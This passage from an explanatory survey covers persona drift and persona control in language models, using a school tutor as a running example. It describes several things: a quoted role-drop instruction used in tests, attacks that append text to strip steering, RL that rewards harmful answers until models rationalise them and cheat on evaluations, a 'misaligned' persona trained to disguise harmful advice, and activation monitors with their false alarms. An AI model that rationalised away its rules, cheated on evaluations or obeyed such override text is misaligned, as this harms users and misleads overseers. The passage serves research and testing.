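For the high persona, the observers' score fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1, 4.8 in Llama 3.3 70B and only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bigger models don't necessarily hold a persona better. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) found that larger models drifted more than smaller ones over 36-turn conversations, and that assigning a persona was not enough to keep their identity consistent. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave steadier questionnaire answers, so size may help with self-description but not with behaviour.

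How long a test should last depends on how people use the product, and the average conversation length can be misleading. *RealCompanion* (2026) collects ten people's complete conversations with an AI companion, and two of the relationships account for 73% of the messages. A school whose pupils differ this much would need to test its AI tutor on both short chats and conversations that run all term.

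### When a session resumes

A persona can also disappear suddenly. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul, told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord (the chat service they were using), and referred to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, he saw no failures in 46 attempts, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word. This counts against the obvious explanation, which was that the persona had gradually been displaced by "heartbeat" messages, sent regularly by software to make the agent check whether anything needed doing.

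The real cause was that the software running the agent's sessions added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. A chat model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the software has to send it the system prompt, the saved conversation and the new message every time. In one logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the 21 messages of history remained. The model still received the conversation in which it had been Paul, but with only the underlying assistant's standard system prompt.

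Fraile Navarro calls the result *latent identity reversion*. The history still contains information about the persona, but the model no longer speaks as that persona. He reproduced it by supplying the persona only on the first turn, sending between 1 and 15 heartbeats, and then sending the user's original greeting. The agent failed to speak as the persona in 37 of 40 sessions, and in none of 20 when the persona was present on every turn. It failed in all ten sessions with a single heartbeat, so the change was sudden, unlike the slow drift in the earlier experiments.

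Even after losing the system prompt, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions where an ordinary conversation with a person replaced the heartbeats. This fits the idea that models copy their earlier replies, since a friendly chat leaves many examples of Paul, while a heartbeat leaves only a bare acknowledgement. Putting the persona back in the system prompt after a heartbeat restored it in all ten sessions tested.

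The failure can be hard to see from outside. In the original incident, the user objected that they were reading the agent's messages on Discord, and the agent went back to normal. The same objection worked in only 13 of 37 replicated failures. Even after an apparent recovery, only 1 of 18 agents answered as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", while all 17 agents in the control group did. In another test, where the greeting didn't mention Paul by name, none of the ten agents treated him as someone else, but all ten then identified themselves as Claude.

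In these figures, Fraile Navarro counted an answer such as "Paul, running on Opus 4.5" as in character, a rule he added after his coders disagreed. Under the original rule, the result was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, which leads to the same conclusion. He tested one model with one kind of agent software, but developers of several other agent programs have reported that their programs lost the system prompt in the same way.

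A tutor that loses its system prompt can keep chatting normally without its rule against doing homework. A school would mind this, even if it didn't mind the tutor admitting to being Claude. The developer should log the full request on the first turn and on a resumed turn, and check that both contain the persona prompt. It also helps to ask the resumed tutor a neutral question about who it is, once after an ordinary chat and once after an automated message. A steering vector would need a similar check if the software sets it only at the start of a session.

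The obvious fix for a missing persona prompt is to send it again on every turn, and the maintainers of OpenClaw, the software behind Paul, later made this the default. Resending the prompt can't prevent slow drift, though, because the models in *Stable Personas* drifted with their prompts in place.

### What reminders achieve

The simplest remedy for slow drift is to remind the model of its persona during the conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested the timing and content of these reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them from the student. Four judges scored only the latest four turns for symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54, so that earlier replies couldn't raise the score.

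The researchers repeated the whole persona prompt, gave a two-sentence reminder to follow it, or had another model write a specific correction. They gave some of these reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24, and others only when the score had moved by more than about 4 points since turn 4. The last column of the table shows how much more slowly the score fell after turn 8 with reminders than without.

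| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder helped, but none stopped the decline. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in separate analyses of high and moderate symptoms.

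Waiting for drift before reminding the model of its persona gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't save reminders. The fixed schedule used three, while the drift detector typically triggered four repetitions of the persona or five short reminders. Leins and colleagues point out that a detector can react only after the persona has drifted, and a less sensitive one might have triggered fewer reminders. For the school's tutor, repeating the persona prompt every few messages is cheaper than running a judge throughout the conversation, and there is no evidence here that it works less well.

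A reminder's effect also seems to wear off quickly. The software inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over a four-turn stretch without a reminder but hardly changed over a stretch with one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because the stretches without reminders include the steep fall at the beginning. Five reminders gave slightly steadier scores than three.

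The specific corrections did much better. A separate model received the persona, the latest four turns and a list of how far each of 18 symptoms had moved from its level at turn 4. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to show more or less of. But the judges scored those same 18 symptoms, so the corrections described almost exactly what the test would measure. A fairer test would score something the correcting model hadn't seen, such as whether teachers find the student believable. Of the 7.7 points lost with specific corrections, the fitted decline after turn 8 accounts for only about 1.6, and most of the rest was lost before the first correction could have any effect. An earlier first correction might therefore preserve more of the persona.

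Reminders can also help in much longer conversations. *AI YOU Town* (2026) compares a persona prompt given once with one that the software periodically refreshes from stored memories. Over 100-turn dialogues, refreshing improved every measure of the persona, particularly the consistency of its style. In a 100-turn game of Werewolf, where seven agents accuse and try to persuade each other, refreshing reduced personality drift in three of four models. For GPT-4o-mini, drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was already low, it rose slightly from 0.013 to 0.015. Developers should therefore measure drift before adding reminders, since a stable model may gain nothing from them.

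### When models talk to each other

A fine-tuned persona shouldn't depend on reminders, because it is stored in the model's weights. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) tested this in *Point of Order* by simulating court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions. They compared models fine-tuned on transcripts of real participants with models given only detailed persona prompts. They then used a classifier to predict which participant each simulated utterance belonged to, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of each meeting.

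With prompts alone, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B and 12 in Qwen 2.5 72B. With fine-tuning on transcripts that also labelled what each utterance did, such as proposing a motion, accuracy rose by 3 and 8 points respectively. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy barely changed with either method. These results are promising but hardly conclusive evidence that fine-tuning reduces persona drift, because the uncertainty is large (±16 points for the prompted GPT model) and the other measure, whether an utterance could plausibly have come from the participant, showed no clear gain in consistency.

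The drift in this experiment can't have come from a growing history leaving less room for the prompted personas, because the models never saw more than the latest 1,024 tokens of a meeting. The speakers may instead have copied each other's recent remarks, or the end of a meeting may contain more routine votes and thanks, which sound alike whoever says them.

In simulations like these, each model responds to other models, whose habits can reinforce its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of a model debated, their replies moved towards a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

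Their numerical evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than it looks. They score each model by dividing the average squared distance between its final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of its own final replies, and they treat any score above 1 as separation. But the distance between two groups includes the spread within both, so the score is always above 1. Two groups of equal spread that overlapped completely would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08 and is clearly distinct, but the other seven models scored between 1.50 and 2.39. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that those seven are separate.

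Anthropic reported the most extreme known case in 2025, when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to become more like its partner, some more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew other models towards its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

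This matters for drift tests because developers often use a model to play the user. Li and colleagues paired two copies of the same chatbot, so some of the drift they measured may come from the pairing and might not occur with a human user. If the school's developer uses the tutor's own model to play the pupil, the two may develop a shared style that wouldn't arise with a real pupil. The developer can check for this by repeating the test with other models as the pupil and with messages from real pupils. Because recorded messages are fixed, the tutor's style can't influence them, but they may not follow from what it says.

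## Training the persona into the model

A persona trained into the weights needs neither a prompt nor a steering vector. In the simulated meetings, the fine-tuned speakers seemed to drift less than the prompted ones. The school's developer would still want to know whether a pupil's messages can make a trained tutor drop its persona, and whether the next round of training will remove that persona.

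### From a written character to a trained one

AI companies had been training characters into their models for some time before *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open method, which has three steps.

1. Write a constitution, which here means about ten first-person statements. In the one for a humorous assistant, the character isn't afraid to tease gently and can joke about its own imperfections.
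2. Distil the character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of messages in character. The model in training answers the same messages without it. Preference training then makes the first kind of answer more likely than the second.
3. Have the model write about itself. It answers ten requests, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these 12,000 transcripts.

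They leave the constitution out of the prompts they train on, so the model learns to behave this way without instructions. For each message, step 2 mainly minimises

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (a − b))

where σ is the logistic function, a is how far training has raised the log-probability of the larger model's answer, and b is the same for the smaller model's own answer. At the start, a and b are both 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the first log-probability by 10 and lowers the second by 10, σ becomes 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

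Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight of the personas are mostly about manner, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and remorseful. The other three involve values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths for the good of humanity, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one disguises harmful advice as helpful.

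One request for a haiku suggests what the third step adds. The original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, and the humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after step 2. After step 3, it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

### Which traits a trained model prefers

Since self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour, Maiya and colleagues measured what the models chose to do. They gave a model two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary message, and an LLM judge decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices they computed Elo ratings, which come from chess:

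probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If two traits have the same rating, a model chooses each one half the time, but if one is rated 200 points higher, the model chooses it 76% of the time.

Training on the loving constitution made the three models rank the traits more similarly, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. Training also lowered the ratings of opposing traits, although the constitutions describe only what the character should be like. The loving and flourishing personas both became less arrogant, but the flourishing one moved more towards ethics and away from sycophancy. If a school wants a warm tutor that doesn't flatter, the developer can use ratings like these to see whether a draft constitution strengthens warmth or flattery, then reword it and train again.

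### Telling the model to drop its role

The main test compared four methods: a system prompt containing the constitution, steering, distillation alone (steps 1 and 2), and the full method. Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 messages, each followed in turn by each of eight instructions to drop the role, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They trained a small classifier on ordinary replies from all four methods and used it to identify the persona behind each new reply. If the classifier could no longer identify the persona, the model had presumably dropped it.

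With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The two trained versions had the highest average scores, and the full method beat distillation alone.

Steering may have failed in Qwen because of poor tuning rather than a flaw in the method. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the steering strengths by hand until the replies looked similar, and ended up with 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. A proper sweep might have found a better setting. They consider the need for such tuning a drawback of steering, which seems fair, since the same training recipe worked on all three models.

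Averaging over the eight instructions also mixes two kinds of request. About half ask the model to be natural or to answer as itself. A trained model can obey these and stay in character, because the character is now its normal behaviour. The others ask for a neutral style, such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A good tutor should obey these, just as it should obey a request for no jokes. A developer who repeats this test should score the two kinds separately, because a high score is desirable only for the first.

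### Taking over a conversation

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model answered. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in this second reply, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Model | Distillation alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
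| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Models tend to copy earlier replies in a conversation, and in this test the only earlier reply was bland and out of character. The models that had also trained on their own reflections copied it less. This would help a school that switches to a newly trained tutoring model while pupils are partway through their homework. However, the test used only one such reply, and a real conversation may contain thirty.

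### Coherence, abilities and the choice of judge

Maiya and colleagues also had a judge pick the more coherent of two replies, given the intended persona. They discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the judge picked the full method's reply.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
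| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Only Gemma's result is close to a tie. It played its personas more naturally than the other two models when prompted, so training had less to improve.

GLM 4.5 Air judged both this test and the trait choices in the previous one. It had also written the in-character answers for step 2, so it may well favor replies that resemble its own, which the trained models had learned to produce. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based classifiers could make the results biased or circular, and recommend human raters and other judges. This bias is less of a concern in the comparison with distillation alone, because both versions had learned from GLM.

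Training appears to reduce general ability only slightly. On MMLU, Llama scored 67.4% before training, 65.3% with the loving persona and 64.1% with the flourishing one, and these drops are within the margin of error. The misaligned persona scored 53.9%, but under its constitution it is supposed to give subtly misleading answers. Maiya and colleagues reported no other notable losses on five benchmarks, but in their figures Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both well-meaning personas. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5% to about 70%. Better common sense would not make up for a tutor repeating more misconceptions, so the school should test the abilities it needs instead of relying on an average.

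### New situations and the wording of a constitution

All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used newer and larger models to test whether a trained character carries over to situations unlike the training data. Their character is moderately cautious with money. It should take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but give up a guaranteed $5 for a 75% chance of $600. They trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on open-ended situations, then tested them on menus of numbered bets and on five variations, such as choosing freely how to divide a budget.

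For comparison, they trained other copies directly on examples of the menus. On four of the five variations, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for direct training. Those two averages somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of 12 constitutions. In the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Character training also had unintended side effects. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and the largest Gemma model turned down every good bet that was close to the borderline.

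Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures that began with "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Similarly, the school might write "I am patient with people who repeat their mistakes" instead of listing the steps a patient tutor would follow. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. The Gemma models barely changed for the first few million tokens before improving sharply, so a developer who stops early could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

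Shortening the prompt is another way to test how much of a character has moved into the weights. *OSPD* (2026), a method for training characters from novels into a model, divides the model's performance with a profile of about 100 tokens by its performance with one of about 2,000. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model no longer depends on the details in the longer profile, but it could also mean that the model plays the character equally badly with both.

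### What later training can undo

Later training can weaken a trained persona because it changes the same weights, a problem that prompts and vectors don't share. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested an extreme case. They trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, including rules against causing harm and against cheating in evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests, as long as the request looked like a mathematics problem.

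Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, versus 82% for the original model. By the end, the two rates were about the same. Rewarding good behaviour on some of the other prompts kept the final rate to 65%. The rule against harm contributed little to the delay, since a model trained without it showed a similar delay.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models also argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't restore the refusals. Some effects of the training survived, however. Lying barely rose in these models compared with the original, and models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks still cheated less than the original on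 tasks of another kind. It made little difference whether a constitution gave reasons for its rules.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) introduced a persona during pre-training by adding short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the documents, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Values added from the start carried over to unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding the same reflections only at the end of pre-training did not have this effect. The assistant fully showed the persona's values only after post-training that included matching examples.

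Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples then weakened the values of every model, though the models that had the persona from the start still showed them more strongly than the others. Refusals weakened more, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When Minder and colleagues mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, that rate stayed at about 2%, and the models also regained most of the lost values. If the school later fine-tunes its tutor on a new syllabus, it would probably be wise to mix in some of the original persona conversations.

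*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to take on malicious characters complied far more often with adversarial prompts that suited the character. A game studio that trains a model to play a villain therefore needs to test the model's responses to such prompts as well as the villain's dialogue.

### A separate channel for control

All these methods leave the developer's instructions and the user's text in one stream, where one can imitate or contradict the other. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, changed the model itself to separate them. Their argument starts from how an ordinary model predicts the next piece of text x from the context c. In effect, it has to guess what kind of text it is reading, f, and average over the possibilities:

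p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) p(f | c)

Suppose that f can be playful or solemn, and that the next sentence is a joke 80% of the time in playful text and 10% of the time in solemn text. If the context makes the model 90% sure that the text is playful, the probability of a joke is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A pupil who writes a few solemn sentences might reduce that 90% to 20%. The probability of a joke then falls to

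0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The pupil has changed the tutor's manner without giving it any instructions. If the developer can set f directly, the second factor drops out of the formula and the probability of a joke stays at 80%. This case is idealized, because in practice the context can still affect the first factor.

When pre-training a model called Mancelle-3B, Castillo and colleagues gave a separate network, the encoder, a list of features present in or absent from the coming stretch of text, drawn from a set of 844. The main network could read the encoder's output but not change it. The researchers also joined unrelated pieces of text at 15% of the boundaries between segments, so that the context was less reliable and the model had to rely on the features. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them itself.

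To test it, they steered replies towards concepts such as electrical circuits, and a judge scored from 0 to 2 how present the concept was. An attacker then looked for a sentence or two that, when added to the user's message, would remove the concept but leave the reply readable. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight such additions for each concept and kept those that worked.

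| Model and method | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, features from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt after extra training | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |

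Before the attack, the two prompts on stronger models had nearly as much effect as the control channel. The first proposal alone cut their effect by about half.

### Why the share kept can mislead

The prompt on Pythia kept 76% of its score and the prompt on Qwen kept 26%, but they finished at similar scores, 0.34 and 0.32. The Pythia prompt looks robust only because it had little effect to begin with. Replies from an unsteered model score about 0.28, since a judge sometimes finds the concept by chance, so an attack had little steering to remove. In one of the later attacks, the Pythia prompt's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.51.

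With the unsteered score subtracted, the prompt on Qwen added about 0.95 points before the attack and 0.03 after it, so it kept roughly 3% of its effect, compared with 26% without the subtraction. By the same calculation, the control channel kept about 91%. These figures are rough because the unsteered scores come from a larger set of concepts and nobody attacked the unsteered models. Castillo and colleagues recommend reading the share kept alongside the scores. For a second attack, in which a model learned to write the additions through reinforcement learning, they also counted only concepts that were clearly present beforehand. This attack removed 37 of 39 such concepts from the prompted Qwen, but only 2 of 37 from Mancelle when examples supplied the features.

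The last row of the table complicates the case for a separate channel. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on 361,000 conversations in which the prompt named a concept and the reply expressed it. This model still scored higher than Mancelle after the first attack, but lower after two harder ones. The second attack lowered the fine-tuned Pythia's score from 1.65 to 1.14 and Mancelle's from 1.38 to 1.33. In the third, the attacker could calculate the most damaging input directly from the model's weights, and Pythia's score fell from 1.66 to 0.56 while Mancelle's fell from 1.30 to 1.06. Training a model to follow its persona prompt might therefore be enough against a pupil of ordinary persistence.

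The fairest comparison was between two smaller models, Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83. Measured by the share of the original score kept, the two looked about equally robust, again because the ordinary model's steering was weak from the start. However, the ordinary model didn't get the extra training that helped Pythia, so the channel may not account for the whole gap.

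### What the channel costs and where it fails

The small model gained control but lost ability. It answered 20.8% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 30% for the ordinary model and the 25% expected from guessing. Mancelle-3B scored 35%, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57% for Qwen, which had learned from far more text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to training on the same data almost ten times. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small ordinary model was also trained on repeated data and still did better than the small model with control.

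The protection ends when an attacker can access the model's internals. Attackers who could write freely into 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers reduced its score from 1.33 to 0.38. Castillo and colleagues instead subtracted a concept's direction from the activations. Before the replies lost much fluency, this could remove 39% of the channel's effect, but only 11% of a prompt's effect on Qwen. Such attacks would matter to a company that publishes its weights, but not to the school, because pupils who use a tutor through a website can only type.

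Few developers can pre-train a model. The tests also used topics rather than personality traits, so nobody has yet shown that the channel would maintain a trait such as a tutor's patience.

### How much of the training fits in one vector

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that training and steering can have much the same effect, though experiments so far have compared them as rivals. He trained Gemma 2 27B by having it play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. A judge rewarded sound moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, the prompt included a persona meant to undermine the model's ethics.

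He then gave the model 205 stories with a moral choice, such as whether to sell scarce medicine to a poor family or a rich customer. Each choice had a score from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical. Five kinds of hostile persona raised the untrained model's average score by 0.175 and the trained model's by 0.030. Copies trained with random rewards did no better than the untrained model, even when their training included the same personas.

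Next, Singh took a single difference-of-means vector from the trained model and added it to the untrained one at layer 21. The damage from the attacks fell from 0.173 to 0.054. As a share of what training achieved, that is

(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 0.119 / 0.143 = 83%

Much of what the training did for robustness was therefore close to a constant shift in one direction, which is all that ordinary steering does. But the vector for that shift came from the trained model, so training was still needed to get it. Maiya and colleagues took their steering vectors from a prompted model, which may partly explain why training beat steering in their tests. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues took their "evil" vector from a fine-tuned model after prompting had failed to produce one. Training may be better at finding a good direction, but it may not always be needed to apply it.

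A developer who already has a trained tutor can test this inexpensively by extracting the vector, adding it to the untrained model and seeing how much of the persona returns. If most of it does, they have a version of the persona that they can adjust or switch off. They would also need to check the model's accuracy, because the training lowered the score of Singh's model on a test of ethical judgment by about 11 percentage points, and the vector might have a similar effect.

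The result comes from one model, a judge that nobody had checked against human judgments, and a layer and strength chosen using the data. It also depends heavily on the attack. The vector recovered about 94% of the benefit of training for four of the attacks, but only 29% for the fifth, which told the model to be Lord Varys, the scheming spymaster from *Game of Thrones*. Singh switched off individual attention heads during this attack and found 38 that made the trained model's choices worse and 25 that made them better. A single vector can't easily suppress the harmful heads without also suppressing the helpful ones.

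Training didn't fully solve this problem either. The trained model's score rose from 0.045 to 0.167 when it played Varys, but barely changed when it played an unnamed fictional character. Singh saw the same difference in a version trained without hostile personas, so the use of unnamed characters in training doesn't fully explain it. The school should therefore test a trained tutor by asking it to play villains that the model can recognize by name.

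## Monitoring a running model and correcting drift

Tests before release can't cover every conversation, so the school's developer may also want to monitor the tutor while pupils use it. An LLM judge could score every reply, but the school would have to pay to run a second model on all of them. Using the tutor's activations would be cheaper, because the tutor already computes them. The developer can measure how far the activations lie along the direction for a trait and correct the tutor when this measurement leaves its normal range.

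### Projecting activations onto a trait

This measurement is called a projection. It uses the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the results. For activations h and a persona vector v,

reading = (h · v) / length of v

The warmth vector from the earlier example was (3, 1), which has a length of √10, or about 3.16. The warm replies averaged (5, 2) and the cold ones (2, 1), so their readings are

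warm: (5 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 3.16 = 5.4

cold: (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 3.16 = 2.2

A new reply with activations (3, 1) has a reading of 3.2, which is closer to the cold average. Another reply with activations (3, 4) is just as warm, since the first number is the same, but it is longer, and its reading of 4.1 is closer to the warm average. A monitor that uses this vector would therefore miss some cold replies because they are long.

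Real persona vectors overlap slightly with the directions for style and topic, so a change of style alone can shift a reading somewhat. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found an overlap of 0.18 with style and 0.10 with topic. Both are small but far above the 0.0016 expected by chance.

For every reply, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records the projection, a judge's score for the trait, and the model's choice, such as how much money it shares with another player. A developer should collect at least the projection and the judge's score for a while before relying on the projection alone.

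### How far to trust a reading

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for monitoring as well as steering, and Lu and colleagues credit them with showing that the vectors can detect changes in character after fine-tuning. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested the vectors' readings on system prompts that a language model wrote to call for a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The readings rose roughly linearly with the level, except for hallucination, where the relationship was notably weak. The paper attributes this to the complexity of hallucination as a behaviour.

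This test compares readings with what the prompts asked for, but models don't always follow their prompts. It also covers a much wider range of warmth than a tutor would show. Telling a very warm persona from a very cold one is easier than telling which of two replies under the same tutor prompt is colder. The developer needs to check whether the readings can make that finer distinction, using replies from the tutor itself that have been judged for warmth.

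Some behaviours may not have a usable direction. In models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found no usable direction that represents giving in when a user pushes back. In larger models, removing the direction eliminated only about a quarter of the behaviour, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

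Even a fairly good monitor raises many false alarms when drift is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies have drifted, and the monitor flags 80% of these and 10% of the normal ones. It flags 16 drifted replies and 98 normal ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a small correction, but not if it ends the session.

### Preventing a shift during fine-tuning

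The same vectors can help during training. Suppose the school fine-tunes its tutor on old transcripts in which some human tutors were impatient. Chen and colleagues' method, *preventative steering*, adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. The argument is that the vector supplies the impatience that training would otherwise build into the weights. If the training replies have an impatience reading of 10 and the tutor's own replies 4, ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 6 points. If the vector adds those 6 points instead, training doesn't push the weights towards impatience. If it adds 8, training pushes the weights 2 points the other way, and the tutor ends up more patient than before.

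*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for part of this account. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on malicious replies, the training signal pushed its activations further towards "evil", and adding the evil vector reversed that push. But removing this part of the signal only weakened the protection, so something else must also contribute to it.

They also tested whether the method blocks only the unwanted trait. All the training replies were both malicious and in capital letters, and an ideal defence would have let the model learn the capitals but not the malice. They compared preventative steering with *inoculation prompting*, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

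| Defence during training | "Evil" score (0–100) | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Both defences removed more than half of the malice, but also about half of the capitals. Stronger settings blocked the malice almost completely and the capitals with it. A strong defence against impatience might therefore also stop a school's tutor from learning the good habits in the transcripts.

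Preventative steering needs a vector that matches the trait. With a random vector or one for sycophancy, the model became almost as malicious as it did without a defence. Preventative steering also reduced an existing trait much more than inoculation prompting did. In a model that was already strongly malicious, it lowered the maliciousness score by 61 points compared with the same training without a defence, while a set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7 points.

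Most of the remaining malice disappeared when Grant and colleagues tested the defended models under a different system prompt from the one used in training. A developer who tests only under a new prompt could wrongly conclude that the defence was complete.

### Side effects of prevention

Steering a model during training can do less damage than steering it afterwards. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made up more answers. Steering the finished model back to its original rate of hallucination cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, reduced hallucination by the same amount with 79% accuracy and left MMLU scores intact. MMLU scores also barely changed when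 they used the method on harmless medical data, which suggests that using it unnecessarily does little harm to general knowledge.

MMLU doesn't measure safety, though. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on replies full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often a standard set of harmful requests succeeded, and how much the models still hallucinated at the highest strength.

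| Model | Harmful requests, strength 0 | Harmful requests, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucinated replies had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector mostly counteracted this. The change happened to improve safety, but sycophancy vectors had mixed effects. In the larger Qwen model, the success rate on this set of requests began and ended at 48%, while compliance with another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any one sweep of the steering strength.

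Chen and Arditi suppressed hallucination much more successfully than Tang and colleagues. This could be because Chen and Arditi steered at every layer instead of just one, or because they trained on true facts instead of replies chosen for their hallucinations. Each of Tang and colleagues' results also comes from a single training run, so small changes may be noise. The large changes in refusal are less likely to be noise, so a developer who uses preventative steering should run more than one safety test on the finished model.

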